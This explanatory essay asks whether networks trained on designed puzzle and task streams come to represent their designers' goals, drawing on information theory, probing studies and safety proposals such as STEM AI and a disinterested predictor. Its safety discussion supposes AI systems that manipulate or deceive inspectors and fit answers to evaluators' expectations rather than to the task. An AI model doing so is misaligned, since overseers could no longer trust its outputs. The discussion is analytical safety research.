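# Does learning to predict designed tasks make an AI system represent its designer's goals?

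## The question and the concepts it needs

Most large AI systems are first trained to predict sequences. A training program feeds a neural network part of a sequence, the network assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the program adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the true continuation more probable. When the sequence is human writing, researchers often argue that the network comes to model the writers' intentions, because an intention helps to predict the next words. Other sequences contain no writing, only tasks that somebody designed, such as puzzles, games, simulated environments and synthetic data. It is an open question whether the argument also holds for these sequences, and almost no experiment has tested it directly.

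Suppose a team writes fifty thousand grid puzzles to teach spatial planning. Each puzzle is an eight-by-eight map with walls, a key, a locked door and an exit, followed by a solution. The team keeps only maps on which walking straight towards the exit leads to a dead end, because a map that can be solved without thinking teaches nothing about planning. A network is then trained only on these puzzles, processing them cell by cell and learning to predict the next cell. The training data includes no sentences, pictures of people or notes on what the puzzles are for. Does predicting the next puzzle well require the network to represent internally what the team wanted?

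The sequence of puzzles is the task stream, the team is its designer, and teaching spatial planning is the designer's goal. The solver is separate from the designer, and in every recorded solution the solver heads for the exit. A network could represent that aim without representing anything about why the team drew the map.

### Bits, priors and hidden causes

Training needs a number for how bad a prediction was. The usual one is log loss, measured in bits, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the network gave to what occurred.

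- If the network gave probability 1/2 to a wall in the next cell, and a wall is there, the loss is 1 bit.
- If it gave probability 1/8, the loss is 3 bits.

A prediction has zero loss when it puts full confidence in the right answer. Training lowers the average loss, so it favours any internal structure that improves predictions. This effect is prediction pressure. *The Case for Scientist AI*, which describes a predictor that the AI safety organisation LawZero is developing, argues for a strong version of this idea, that no system can predict accurately, at least not efficiently, by memorising facts one at a time, so it has to learn general structure, as physicists did with Newton's law of force. That seems right for walls and keys, but it is disputed whether the structure worth learning includes the team's purposes.

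Some information that would help the network is not visible in the data. Suppose two members of the team, Ana and Ben, write the puzzles in batches, with a coin toss deciding who writes each batch, and neither signs them. Ana puts the exit on the top row in 90% of her maps, and Ben does so in 10% of his. The authorship of a batch is then a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences the data. Before a batch begins, the network can do no better than treat the two authors as equally likely. These starting probabilities are its prior. They imply a probability of 1/2 for a top-row exit, so the network's prediction loss on the first exit is 1 bit whether or not it is on the top row. If it is, the probability that Ana is the author rises to 0.9, and the probability of another top-row exit rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The loss on a second top-row exit is then only 0.29 bits.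 Once the author is practically certain, the average loss settles near 0.47 bits per puzzle, about half a bit less than it would be without any information about the author.

Training on many batches of puzzles can build into a system's weights a procedure that adjusts its predictions to the puzzles already seen in the current batch. Researchers use the term meta-learning for training on many tasks so that a system can adapt to a new one from a few observations, without further changes to its weights.

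The prior for Ana and Ben is easy to set, because a coin decides between them. For theories in general, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard rule from the theory of induction, that a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. A theory that takes ten more bits than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's probability, and its log loss on the data has to be ten bits lower before the two are equally probable.

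Neural networks approximate this kind of reasoning at best. Bengio and colleagues point out that several explanations often fit the training data equally well, and that the usual training objectives don't train a network to spread probability over all of them, so it may put all of it on one. A low loss on the grid puzzles would therefore not show which explanation the network had learned, and one based on the team's purpose would be only one candidate.

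### Three things a network might encode

Imagine that the puzzle network predicts superbly. Quite different contents could account for its success:

- Regularities of the tasks. The solver can always reach the key before the door, and walls tend to block the straight line to the exit. These are facts about the maps, and a network can encode them in the way that it would encode the symmetry of snowflakes, which nobody designed.
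- A variable that identifies the source. Something inside the network differs between Ana's batches and Ben's, and ties together features that have no other connection. If Ana also likes symmetrical walls, a top-row exit in one map should raise the network's probability of symmetry in the next.
- The goal of that source. The network encodes what the designer is trying to achieve, this affects its predictions, and it carries over to new tasks that serve the same goal. Internal structure that meets all of these conditions is a goal-level representation.

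Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. Good predictions show that a network has picked up regularities, but they may show nothing more. A network that can tell Ana's maps from Ben's may still not represent what the maps are for. A network can also have a goal-level representation without a source variable, since a stream of tasks from a single unchanging team has no difference in authorship to track. According to a formal argument from work on meta-learning, such a stream calls for no separate representation of the designer at all.

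The condition about carrying over matters most. Suppose the team stops using walls and starts to draw open maps with one-way arrows on the floor, still meant to teach planning. Whatever the network had learned about where walls go is now useless. After a few examples of how arrows behave, a network with a goal-level representation should already give extra probability to maps on which the obvious route fails. Even that result would not be conclusive, because "the obvious route fails" is also a regularity, though a more abstract one, and a network could encode it with no connection to teaching. The doubt shrinks as the new tasks share less with the old ones apart from their purpose, but it's hard to say at what point it should vanish.

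Researchers have two main tools for examining the network's internals. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some quantity from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while it processes an input). An experimenter could train a probe on activations from a thousand of Ana's puzzles and a thousand of Ben's, then test whether it can identify the author of puzzles it has not seen. But the probe could succeed just by detecting the row of the exit, which the network has to record anyway, and the network itself may never combine its activations in the way the probe does.

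The other method, intervention on activations, tests whether the network uses the variable that the probe detects. The experimenter runs the network on one of Ana's batches, replaces the activations that the probe relied on with values typical of Ben's, and checks how the prediction for the next map changes. If the predicted exit moves off the top row, the network was using that variable or something closely related to it. A test for the designer's goal is harder to set up because it needs a stream in which the goal changes while the authors and the surface style stay the same. The altered activations should also shift predictions on kinds of puzzle not used to train the probe.

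### Why the answer matters

Some proposals for safe AI depend on the system not modelling people. Kumar and Garrabrant argue for this approach in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city, and people who inspect the plan and think it looks good. If the system knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, their approval is decent evidence that the plan is good. If the system also has a model of what people approve of, their approval is weaker evidence, because the plan may suit the inspectors' judgement better than it suits the city. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who revises from past papers, whose marks become a worse measure of knowledge of the subject as they rise. They add that a model of human psychology makes manipulation easier, and that a bug in a system that encodes human preferences could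 do more damage than one in a system that only solves puzzles. They don't present these arguments as decisive, and they concede that a system without human models may be hard to put to good use.

Kumar and Garrabrant also saw that even abstract tasks such as puzzle solving carry some information about the people who designed them, especially when the puzzles stand in for problems of more obvious human interest. The grid puzzles raise this problem. The observation is surely true of the data, but it doesn't settle what a network does with the information. A network may leave it unused because it improves predictions too little, or may encode where Ana puts her exits without encoding why she puts them there. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that training in a procedurally generated virtual world was much less likely to produce models of humans than training on human text and video.

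Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training plan called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. The result would be a domain-restricted system, meaning one trained on data from a limited field and no general human text. The hope is that a system without detailed models of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking people. Hubinger acknowledged that a model that reasons only about its own field might still create other models that reason beyond it. He also noted that STEM AI could not help with research on aligning AI to human wishes, because its safety comes from not reasoning about humans.

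But somebody has to write or select the science problems. If predicting them leads the model to represent the people who set them, that weakens the safety case, and how much depends on what the model encodes. An internal marker for "one of Ana's" is of little use for deceiving anyone. A representation of what the examiners hope to see is more concerning because it would let the model, like the student with the past papers, fit its answers to the test instead of the subject. So a developer who inspects a STEM AI for "human models" needs to know which kind of content the inspection can find.

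Representing a goal is also different from having one. Hubinger suspected that modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become an agent itself. Kumar and Garrabrant shared the worry but thought the increase in risk was small. None of them had an experiment to settle how large the effect is.

Steven Byrnes's *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) makes a related proposal for a predictor with no model of itself. Its world model might include, from news reports, the fact that an AI project runs on a certain supercomputer in Mexico, but nothing would identify that project as the predictor. This matters for designed tasks because a network that represents the team as teachers is close to representing a pupil, which is the network itself. A commenter objected that a system often predicts the world better if it represents itself as affecting the world, and that nobody knows how to build a system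 that doesn't. Byrnes conceded that one of his main examples was less clear than he had thought. The objection is weaker for a fixed stream of puzzles, where the network's outputs don't affect the next map, than for a reactive designer, who chooses the next tasks in response to what the learner does.

By contrast, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that does model people. It is the most developed current proposal for a predictor that is not an agent, and the system is meant to model even people who plan and deceive without becoming a planner or deceiver. The predictor takes a statement and returns a probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05. The log loss for that forecast would be 4.3 bits if it rained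 and less than 0.1 bits if it didn't. Most training text enters as a record that a certain person made a certain claim, and the truth of the claim is a latent variable for the predictor to infer. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

People build the dataset here too. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody curate the observations adversarially and that the prior and the data serve purely as evidence. Their safety argument doesn't cover the possibility that someone engineers either one to steer the system. They consider a predictor that explains its data through a hidden strategic actor, much as the puzzle network would explain its maps through the team. They reply that serious harm would still require a coordinated pattern of errors across many safety judgements, and that predictors with such a pattern are rare at every level of training loss. This reply limits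 the harm from such a predictor only under assumptions that nobody has yet tested on a full system, and it leaves open whether prediction pressure would produce such an explanation.

### Three possible answers

One answer is that a network under enough pressure to predict tasks will come to represent the purposes behind them, as in the argument from text, because purposes shape tasks much as they shape sentences. Another is that a network can predict as well as possible by modeling the task distribution, meaning the probability of each task appearing in the stream, without representing the reasons for those probabilities. A third is that the result depends on conditions experimenters can measure, such as the number of designers and goals behind the stream, the variety of tasks, the amount of data and the size of the network.

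## The argument from text and the conditions it relies on

Researchers first linked prediction to purposes in work on language models. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from how people write. A person has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. The person forms an intention from these, such as warning other buyers off a kettle, and writes to carry it out. A training corpus keeps the words but not the beliefs, desires and intention behind them.

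A network can predict text better if it recovers some of what the corpus leaves out. As with Ana's and Ben's exits, the next word is easier to predict once the text so far has made some authors more probable than others. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone has written this, so a network can't continue it well by copying what usually follows. It has to infer what else someone with that belief would probably believe.

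Andreas makes two claims about language models:

- They sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of people the text mentions.
- These representations affect what the model predicts next, much as a writer's own state affects what the writer puts down.

A probe can test the claim about inference, but testing the claim about causal effect requires an intervention. Neither claim implies that the model as a whole has beliefs or intentions of its own.

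### An encyclopedia by three kinds of author

Andreas's small demonstration uses an imaginary encyclopedia whose contributors disagree about the facts. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, equally likely to be of any type, and contains ten propositions drawn from those the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained an LSTM on them. An LSTM is a network that processes a sequence step by step and carries forward a running summary, which here consisted of 512 numbers. Nothing in the data identified who wrote each article.

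When Andreas sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token (tokens are the units of text that the network predicts) identified the author type of held-out articles with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from its average internal state on A-type articles, it generated A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise.

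The 98% is probably as high as it could be. If the two sets of propositions are the same size and don't overlap, and each proposition is one token, an O-type author has a 1 in 16 chance of opening with five propositions from the same set. Those five propositions could equally have come from an A-type or B-type author. These O-type articles make up 1 in 48 of all articles, so no method could do better than 98%.

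The same assumptions determine how strongly prediction training favored tracking authorship. A network that ignored authorship would spread its probability over twice as many propositions as an A-type author uses, which adds one bit of loss per proposition, or ten per article. A network that tracks authorship incurs only about 1.6 bits of extra loss while identifying the author, so its loss on an A-type article is 8.4 bits lower. On an O-type article its loss is 1.6 bits higher, because identifying the author doesn't improve its predictions. The average saving is about 5 bits per article.

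But the authors in this encyclopedia have no goals. They list facts at random, whereas real authors, as Andreas points out, write to achieve particular goals. The results would have been the same if the sentences had been drawn at random from three collections with no authors behind them. The experiment shows that a network can infer an author's type, which is evidence that it represents the source of a text, not the source's goals. Even that representation is close to a surface feature of the text, because it amounts to whether the article so far has drawn on one set of propositions or both.

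### From types of author to aims

Real text is a harder test of the idea. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit separated positive from negative with 92.3% accuracy, and a classifier using all 4,096 units did only slightly better, at 92.9%. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network generated matching reviews, although some of the negative ones contained friendly sentences.

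Andreas counts this as a representation of an intention, since a reviewer sets out to praise or to complain. It is a thin one, because a favourable review tends to use favourable words throughout, so "tone" describes the unit about as well as "what the reviewer is trying to do". The representation also transferred imperfectly to Yelp reviews of businesses, where a simple classifier based on short word sequences did slightly better than the network's features. Radford and colleagues suspected that the network, having been trained on product reviews, was not sensitive to things like hospitality and location.

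For desires, Andreas cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues that used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", who wanted to answer truthfully, raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the questions, so this looks more like a goal that carries over between topics than anything in the encyclopedia does. However, the helpful prompt states the goal in English, while a stream of puzzles contains no such sentence and no other text from which a network could learn what the sentence meant.

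### What the sceptics deny

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form, the observable marks of language, cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and the intent behind it. They imagine a brilliant octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers and learns to predict their replies well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of them. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other speaker is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has no useful answer because it has never been able to connect the word "sticks" to actual sticks. They argue that more eavesdropping wouldn't help, because the messages don't contain that connection.

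Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, similarly holds that a bare language model has no communicative intent. Assigning a high probability to "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is.

These arguments are mostly about what the model itself knows or means, so they weaken Andreas's argument less than one might expect. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), for example, argues that language models learn only to predict tokens, so any intentions they have are intentions to predict tokens. Andreas could agree, since a system can represent somebody's intention without sharing it. Shanahan allows that a language model "encodes" knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does, and a goal-level representation doesn't require the network to know or intend anything in a fuller sense. In *Still "Talking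 About Large Language Models"* (2024), he also objects to reductionist readings of his earlier paper, and he would now say that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction rather than "reduced to" it.

Bender and Koller's point about missing information is harder to answer, and it affects tasks differently from text. They argue that a model trained on Java source code can't learn what the programs do, but they concede that code on GitHub includes unit tests. These pair inputs with expected outputs, which gives a suitably equipped learner some access to meaning. Puzzles with solutions resemble code with unit tests. The walls and doors in the grid puzzles don't refer to anything outside the puzzles, and the solutions show how they work. The objection therefore gives little reason to doubt that a model can learn the content of the tasks, but it still applies to learning the designer's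 purpose, which the maps don't record.

### How the claims stand for current models

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested something close to both of Andreas's claims on Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, then averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion to get a direction in activation space. These directions tracked more than emotional vocabulary. When the dose of a painkiller in a user's message increased from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and nothing else changed, activity along the "terrified" direction rose in the later layers.

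The directions also causally affected the model's choices. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

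The directions in the study tracked the emotion relevant to the words at hand, not a character's lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. It did well on held-out dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. They suggest that the model may retrieve a character's state from earlier text when that state becomes relevant. Emotions are not goals, but if a puzzle network retrieved information about its designer in the same way, a search for a variable that stays active throughout a batch could fail even though the network uses that information.

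Other recent results show why the two claims need separate tests. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), ordinary probes often picked out directions that had little effect on a model's output. Restricting the probes to directions with larger downstream effects improved the experimenters' control over the output by a median of 118% in Gemma models and 17% in Llama models. A model can also represent an intention without acting on it. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), the small model Qwen-3B offered recognition in 65% of 60 test cases where users wanted recognition rather than feedback. The figure rose to 98% after the experimenters strengthened the relevant direction.

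The evidence is less clear for the identity of an author. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined whether language models can tell human text from AI text. In six of 17 tests at the position where the model answers, shifting its activations towards "AI" had a larger effect than the control shifts, and in all six it made the answer "human" more likely. None of the six results would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests, so this is weak evidence of a reversed effect, but it is a reason not to assume that a readable variable has the effect we would expect from its label.

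Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend Andreas's argument to present-day AI assistants. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters from text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. Some of their examples of prediction contain no story. They write that a model needs the algorithm to continue a worked multiplication and the rules to continue chess games. They bring in beliefs, intentions and desires when they discuss stories, speeches and forum discussions.

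### What the argument needs from its data

Five properties of text mostly explain why a story calls for a model of its author when a multiplication doesn't. The encyclopedia shows what happens when each property is missing.

- Many authors. With a single author there is nobody to identify, and the network just learns what that author writes.
- One author per document. If the contributors had taken turns at random within an article, each proposition would carry no information about the next.
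- Consistency within a document. O-type authors lack it, and identifying one of them saves nothing on later propositions.
- Variation between documents. If A-type and B-type authors had believed the same things, telling them apart would have been useless.
- Goals that affect many later tokens. The encyclopedia has beliefs in place of goals, but length matters in the same way. With two propositions per article instead of ten, tracking the author would save about a third of a bit on average instead of 5 bits.

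Designed task streams usually lack the first property. A single team wrote all fifty thousand grid puzzles for a single reason, and the levels a program generates are even more uniform. Hiring more people doesn't fix this by itself, because fifty contributors who follow the same brief share a goal even though their styles differ. A stream does have many authors in the relevant sense if, for example, it consists of levels that players have uploaded to a game, or puzzles from teams with different aims.

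*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) suggests that similarity among the training text's authors also matters. The experimenters trained a small transformer from scratch on arithmetic equations produced by artificial agents, some more truthful than others. When several agents were similarly truthful, a linear probe could predict whether the model would answer truthfully. Without such a group, prediction was harder and the model's behaviour varied widely. These equations are closer to a designed task stream than product reviews are, but the agents correspond to task solvers, not designers.

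Designed tasks usually have too few authors for goals to vary between documents, and a goal that never changes gives the network nothing to distinguish. Goals can still vary if some puzzles are there to teach, others to test and others to expose a known weakness. But the goals then have to cut across the visible types of task. If every teaching puzzle is a maze and every test is a card game, the network can tell them apart by the cards without representing their goals. Goals cut across topics much more in text, because people try to persuade each other about subjects as different as kettles and elections.

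Whether a stream has one author per document depends on how the developer arranges it. For a network, a document is in effect the stretch of data it can use to make a prediction. Identifying the author helps predict Ana's and Ben's exits only because their puzzles come in batches. If the developer shuffles the puzzles one by one, as is common with training data, the exit in one map carries no information about the exit in the next, and the loss stays at 1 bit. A large task can still serve as its own document. For example, the first rooms of a long game level may reveal who built it while much of the level is still left to predict.

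Consistency is the condition that designed tasks meet best. A program applies the same rule to every map, which human writers can't be expected to do. Still, good designers often vary the surface details of their tasks so that a solver can't rely on shortcuts, and this removes the easy clues to the purpose even though the purpose stays the same.

The most serious difference between designed tasks and text is how goals influence later tokens. A writer's intention affects each new sentence, while the puzzle team's goal affects only which maps it keeps. Given a map, the recorded solution depends on that map and the solver's wish to reach the exit, so the team's reasons can help predict the map's 64 cells but not the solution. If the maps come from a random generator, a network that has learned the team's filter saves 1 bit per map when the team keeps half of them, and about 10 bits when it keeps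 one in a thousand. Ten bits is substantial, but the network can save all of them by learning what the kept maps have in common. Representing why the team wanted such maps would be worthwhile only if it helped predict something further. Records of play, such as chess games, are more like text because a player's aim affects every move, but that aim is the player's, not the game designer's.

A designer's goal does extend beyond a single task when the tasks form a course. Suppose that one map introduces the key, the next adds a locked door and a third hides the key behind a wall. A stream of many such courses, kept in order and made by different designers teaching different skills, would meet all five conditions. A network could infer a course's purpose from the first few maps and give extra probability to the right new obstacle before it appeared. None of the experiments above used such a stream.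 Even if one did, "each map adds one difficulty to the last" is also a regularity, open to the same doubt as "the obvious route fails".

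## Theory: when assuming a goal gives a shorter description of the tasks

"The obvious route fails" and "the team wants to teach planning" both fit the same fifty thousand maps. One way to compare such descriptions is to count the bits each one needs. This is the idea behind the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as data compression. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives its simplest form. The best hypothesis H for some data D is the one that minimises

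L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data with its help. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities, the second term is just the log loss added up over the data.

Grünwald's first example is a 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001, which a one-line program can print. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. The first term is meant to prevent overfitting. A complicated enough curve passes through every point on a graph, but describing the curve takes so many bits that the description is no shorter than a list of the points.

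### A worked example

Suppose the puzzle team designs a simpler kind of task. Each task shows a room of 16 cells with a door and some screens, then reveals which cell holds a target. The team wants to teach solvers to search, so it always puts the target out of sight of the door. Every layout of screens leaves exactly four cells hidden from the door, and the team picks one at random. A predictor sees the layout (the context) first, so only the target needs describing.

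Three models could describe the targets:

- A uniform model treats all 16 cells as equally likely. It costs nothing to state and 4 bits per task.
- A table lists the four permitted cells for each layout. There are 1,820 ways to choose four cells from 16, so an entry takes log2(1820), or about 10.8 bits, and a table for 64 layouts takes 693. Each target then costs 2 bits.
- A goal model states what the team wants, plus a rule for choosing tasks that serve it. The four cells follow from these for any layout. Let it cost 300 bits to state. Each target again costs 2 bits.

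| Model | Bits to state it | Bits per task | Repays itself after | Total for 1,000 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0 | 4 | – | 4,000 |
| Table, 64 layouts | 693 | 2 | 347 tasks | 2,693 |
| Goal | 300 | 2 | 150 tasks | 2,300 |

The table and the goal model predict equally well, so the difference in their description lengths stays at 393 bits however many tasks follow, or 0.0004 bits per task over a million tasks. The difference depends on the number of layouts. A table takes 292 bits for 27 layouts and 303 for 28, so the goal model is shorter only when there are at least 28 layouts. A layout also has to recur six times before its table entry shortens the total description, so a table is worse than no model when nearly every layout is new.

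The result depends on the assumption that the goal model takes 300 bits. If it took 100 bits, it would be shorter than the table from 10 layouts up. If it took 3,000, it would be shorter only from 278 layouts up. Grünwald describes this as a general problem with two-part codes, because the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, which could make the answer arbitrary. The invariance theorem is a partial remedy. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that print the same data differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. But the constant can easily be larger than 300 bits, so the theorem doesn't help with an example this small.

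Nobody knows how many bits a neural network needs to describe a goal. The number presumably depends on what the network has already learned. A model trained on human text, which includes many examples of people hiding things so that others will look for them, might need only a few more bits to describe this team. A domain-restricted system would have to describe the goal in full, which would shorten the total description only if it saved more bits on the rooms than the goal required.

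### A rule with no goal in it

The comparison so far favors the goal model because the table is a weak alternative. A stronger alternative is the rule "the target is out of sight of the door". A short program can compute lines of sight without referring to anyone who wants solvers to search. If that program takes 120 bits, the rule gives a shorter description than the goal model for any number of layouts and tasks.

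The goal model can be shorter when several kinds of task share one goal. Suppose 240 of its 300 bits state the goal and a general method for working out what serves it, and the other 60 describe how rooms work. The team then adds drawers, mazes and card layouts, all meant to teach searching. Each new kind of task adds 60 bits to the goal model, whereas a predictor without the goal needs a new 120-bit rule. Both take 480 bits for four kinds of task, and the goal model is shorter from the fifth. These numbers are also invented, but the need for variety doesn't depend on them. Adding more rooms of the same kind never favors the goal model, which gains an advantage only from new kinds of task with the same purpose, and only if the goal shortens the description of each one.

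### Paying for a model without stating it

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use a different code, the prequential code, which, like training, doesn't involve writing out a model. Alice and Bob both have a set of inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels. They also share a network architecture, its starting weights and a training procedure. Alice encodes the first block of labels with the untrained network. Bob decodes the block, both train their copies of the network on it, and they use the updated network for the next block. The total message length is the sum of the log losses on each block, measured before training on that block. The amount by which this total exceeds the finished network's loss is called the regret, and it corresponds to L(H).

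Yang and colleagues prove that when a trained network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of its weights. On two standard sets of labelled images, the regret also correlated above 0.9 with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on training data and on new data. The theorem doesn't cover the rooms, where 2 bits per target remain unpredictable, but the same calculation works there.

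A learner that doesn't know the goal might treat every set of four cells in a new layout as equally likely. Its first target then takes 4 bits to encode, 2 more than necessary. The second, third and fourth distinct cells take 2.3, 2.8 and 3.7 bits more than necessary, and repeats take no extra bits. These extra bits total 10.8, exactly the length of the table entry, so the learner's poor predictions in an unfamiliar layout add as many bits as writing out the entry would.

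An experimenter could therefore measure the difference between the models. On familiar layouts the table and the goal model have the same loss, but on a new layout the learner with the table has about 10.8 extra bits of loss, while the learners with the goal and the line-of-sight rule have none. To distinguish that rule from the goal, the experimenter has to change the kind of task.

### When somebody chose the examples

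A designer's purpose can also change how much a single task reveals. For example, a target on an empty four-by-four grid might follow one of two equally likely rules. The corner rule allows only the four corner cells, while the edge rule allows any of the twelve cells along the edge. If the first example shows the target in a corner, how strongly this favours the corner rule depends on how the example was produced.

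Under what psychologists call weak sampling, somebody picks a cell without regard to the rule and then reports whether the rule allows it. Both rules allow a corner, so learning that a corner is allowed leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Under strong sampling, the example is drawn at random from the cells the rule allows. A given corner then has probability 1/4 under the corner rule and 1/12 under the edge rule, so the odds become 3 to 1 in favor of the corner rule. Three corner examples in a row would make them 27 to 1.

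A teacher's example can be stronger evidence still. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher who knows the concept h and picks an example d to get it across, and a learner who takes this into account:

- P_teacher(d|h) ∝ P_learner(h|d)^α
- P_learner(h|d) ∝ P_teacher(d|h) × P(h)

The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours examples that would convince the learner. Each line depends on the other, so one solves them by updating each in turn. With α = 1 and a learner who begins by assuming weak sampling, the corner example gives odds of 5 to 1 for the corner rule after one round and 13 to 1 after two, and the odds keep rising. They rise because a teacher of the edge rule could have shown an edge cell away from the corners, which would have ruled out the corner rule at once. A corner therefore suggests that the teacher had no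 such cell to show. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths tested the model in three experiments, on concepts defined by rules, prototypes and causal structure, and report that it fitted people's behaviour well.

Purposeful selection therefore adds information to a task stream, but a network doesn't necessarily have to model the teacher to use it. A person in a single lesson makes up for having no record of earlier lessons by assuming the teacher is helpful, whereas a network trained on thousands of batches has that record. If 13 out of 14 batches that open with a corner follow the corner rule, the network can learn the odds by counting, as it learned Ana's habits. A model of teaching would improve its predictions mainly where it has few earlier examples, as in the first batches of a new kind of lesson, or perhaps where a teacher adapts to the learner. It could also make them worse. If the team had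 drawn that first corner at random, odds of 13 to 1 would be overconfident.

Sudoku is a clearer case of a constraint that comes from designers but needs no model of them. Setters guarantee that each puzzle has exactly one solution. If the clues contained no 8 and no 9, swapping every 8 with every 9 in the solution would produce a second solution, so a valid puzzle must show at least eight of the nine digits. A predictor that reads the clues one at a time and has seen only seven different digits before the last clue can be certain that this clue is one of the missing two. Experienced solvers also use the guarantee when they reject a move that would leave two digits interchangeable. This only saves them work, since the clues and the rules already determine the solution.

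All of this depends only on the fact that valid puzzles have exactly one solution, which a program can check. Setters insist on a single solution because a puzzle with two answers is unfair to the solver. Knowing this reason, like knowing the team's reasons for keeping a map, would help only if it also predicted something else, such as how difficult the puzzles are.

### Agents, devices and real patterns

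In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) show how to calculate whether a system's behaviour is better described by a goal or by a mechanical rule. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a system from its physical make-up and predicting it as a rational agent that will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. Orseau and colleagues define a device as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent as a goal plus a way of pursuing it. They give the two kinds of description equal prior probability and use Bayes' rule to compare how well the behaviour supports each.

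Some cases are easy to judge informally. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. For a thermostat, describing the goal takes about as many words as describing the mechanism. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is mechanically a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, so "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description.

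For the experiments, they moved a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions chose each step from the previous step and whatever lay directly ahead, which makes 24 possible situations. The agent descriptions headed for one of the balloons by the best route, with some rate of error. The paper gives log losses in natural units, which come to the following in bits:

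| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Follows the walls | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches a balloon by a needlessly long route | 121 | 104 |
| Sets off for one balloon, then switches to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The straight path favoured the agent description by about 10 bits, or odds of roughly 940 to 1. The inefficient path still counted as an agent's because reaching that balloon at all was hard. For the switch, the agent description had the lower loss only because it allowed for changes of goal. Without that allowance, its loss was 133 bits, higher than the device description's. On the random path, both descriptions did slightly worse than blind guessing, which would have a loss of 200 bits.

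Following the walls is the closest parallel to the rooms. A short reactive rule describes this behavior, even though it looks purposeful and it is natural to say that the system "wants to avoid walls". Given that rule, assuming a goal explains nothing further, much as the team's wish to teach explains nothing further about the rooms once we have the line-of-sight rule.

The agent descriptions also had an advantage because they came with a map of the grid and a planning method, and the calculation added no penalty for either. Orseau and colleagues note a related problem: if the prior penalizes devices for computing time but doesn't penalize agents for planning, nearly everything may look like an agent. They suggest a larger penalty on goals to compensate. In the room example, part of the stipulated 300 bits accounts for this planning method. The triangle is also a player rather than a designer.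 To apply the test to a designer, one would treat layouts as the inputs and placements of the target as the outputs. The mathematics allows this, but Orseau and colleagues didn't try it.

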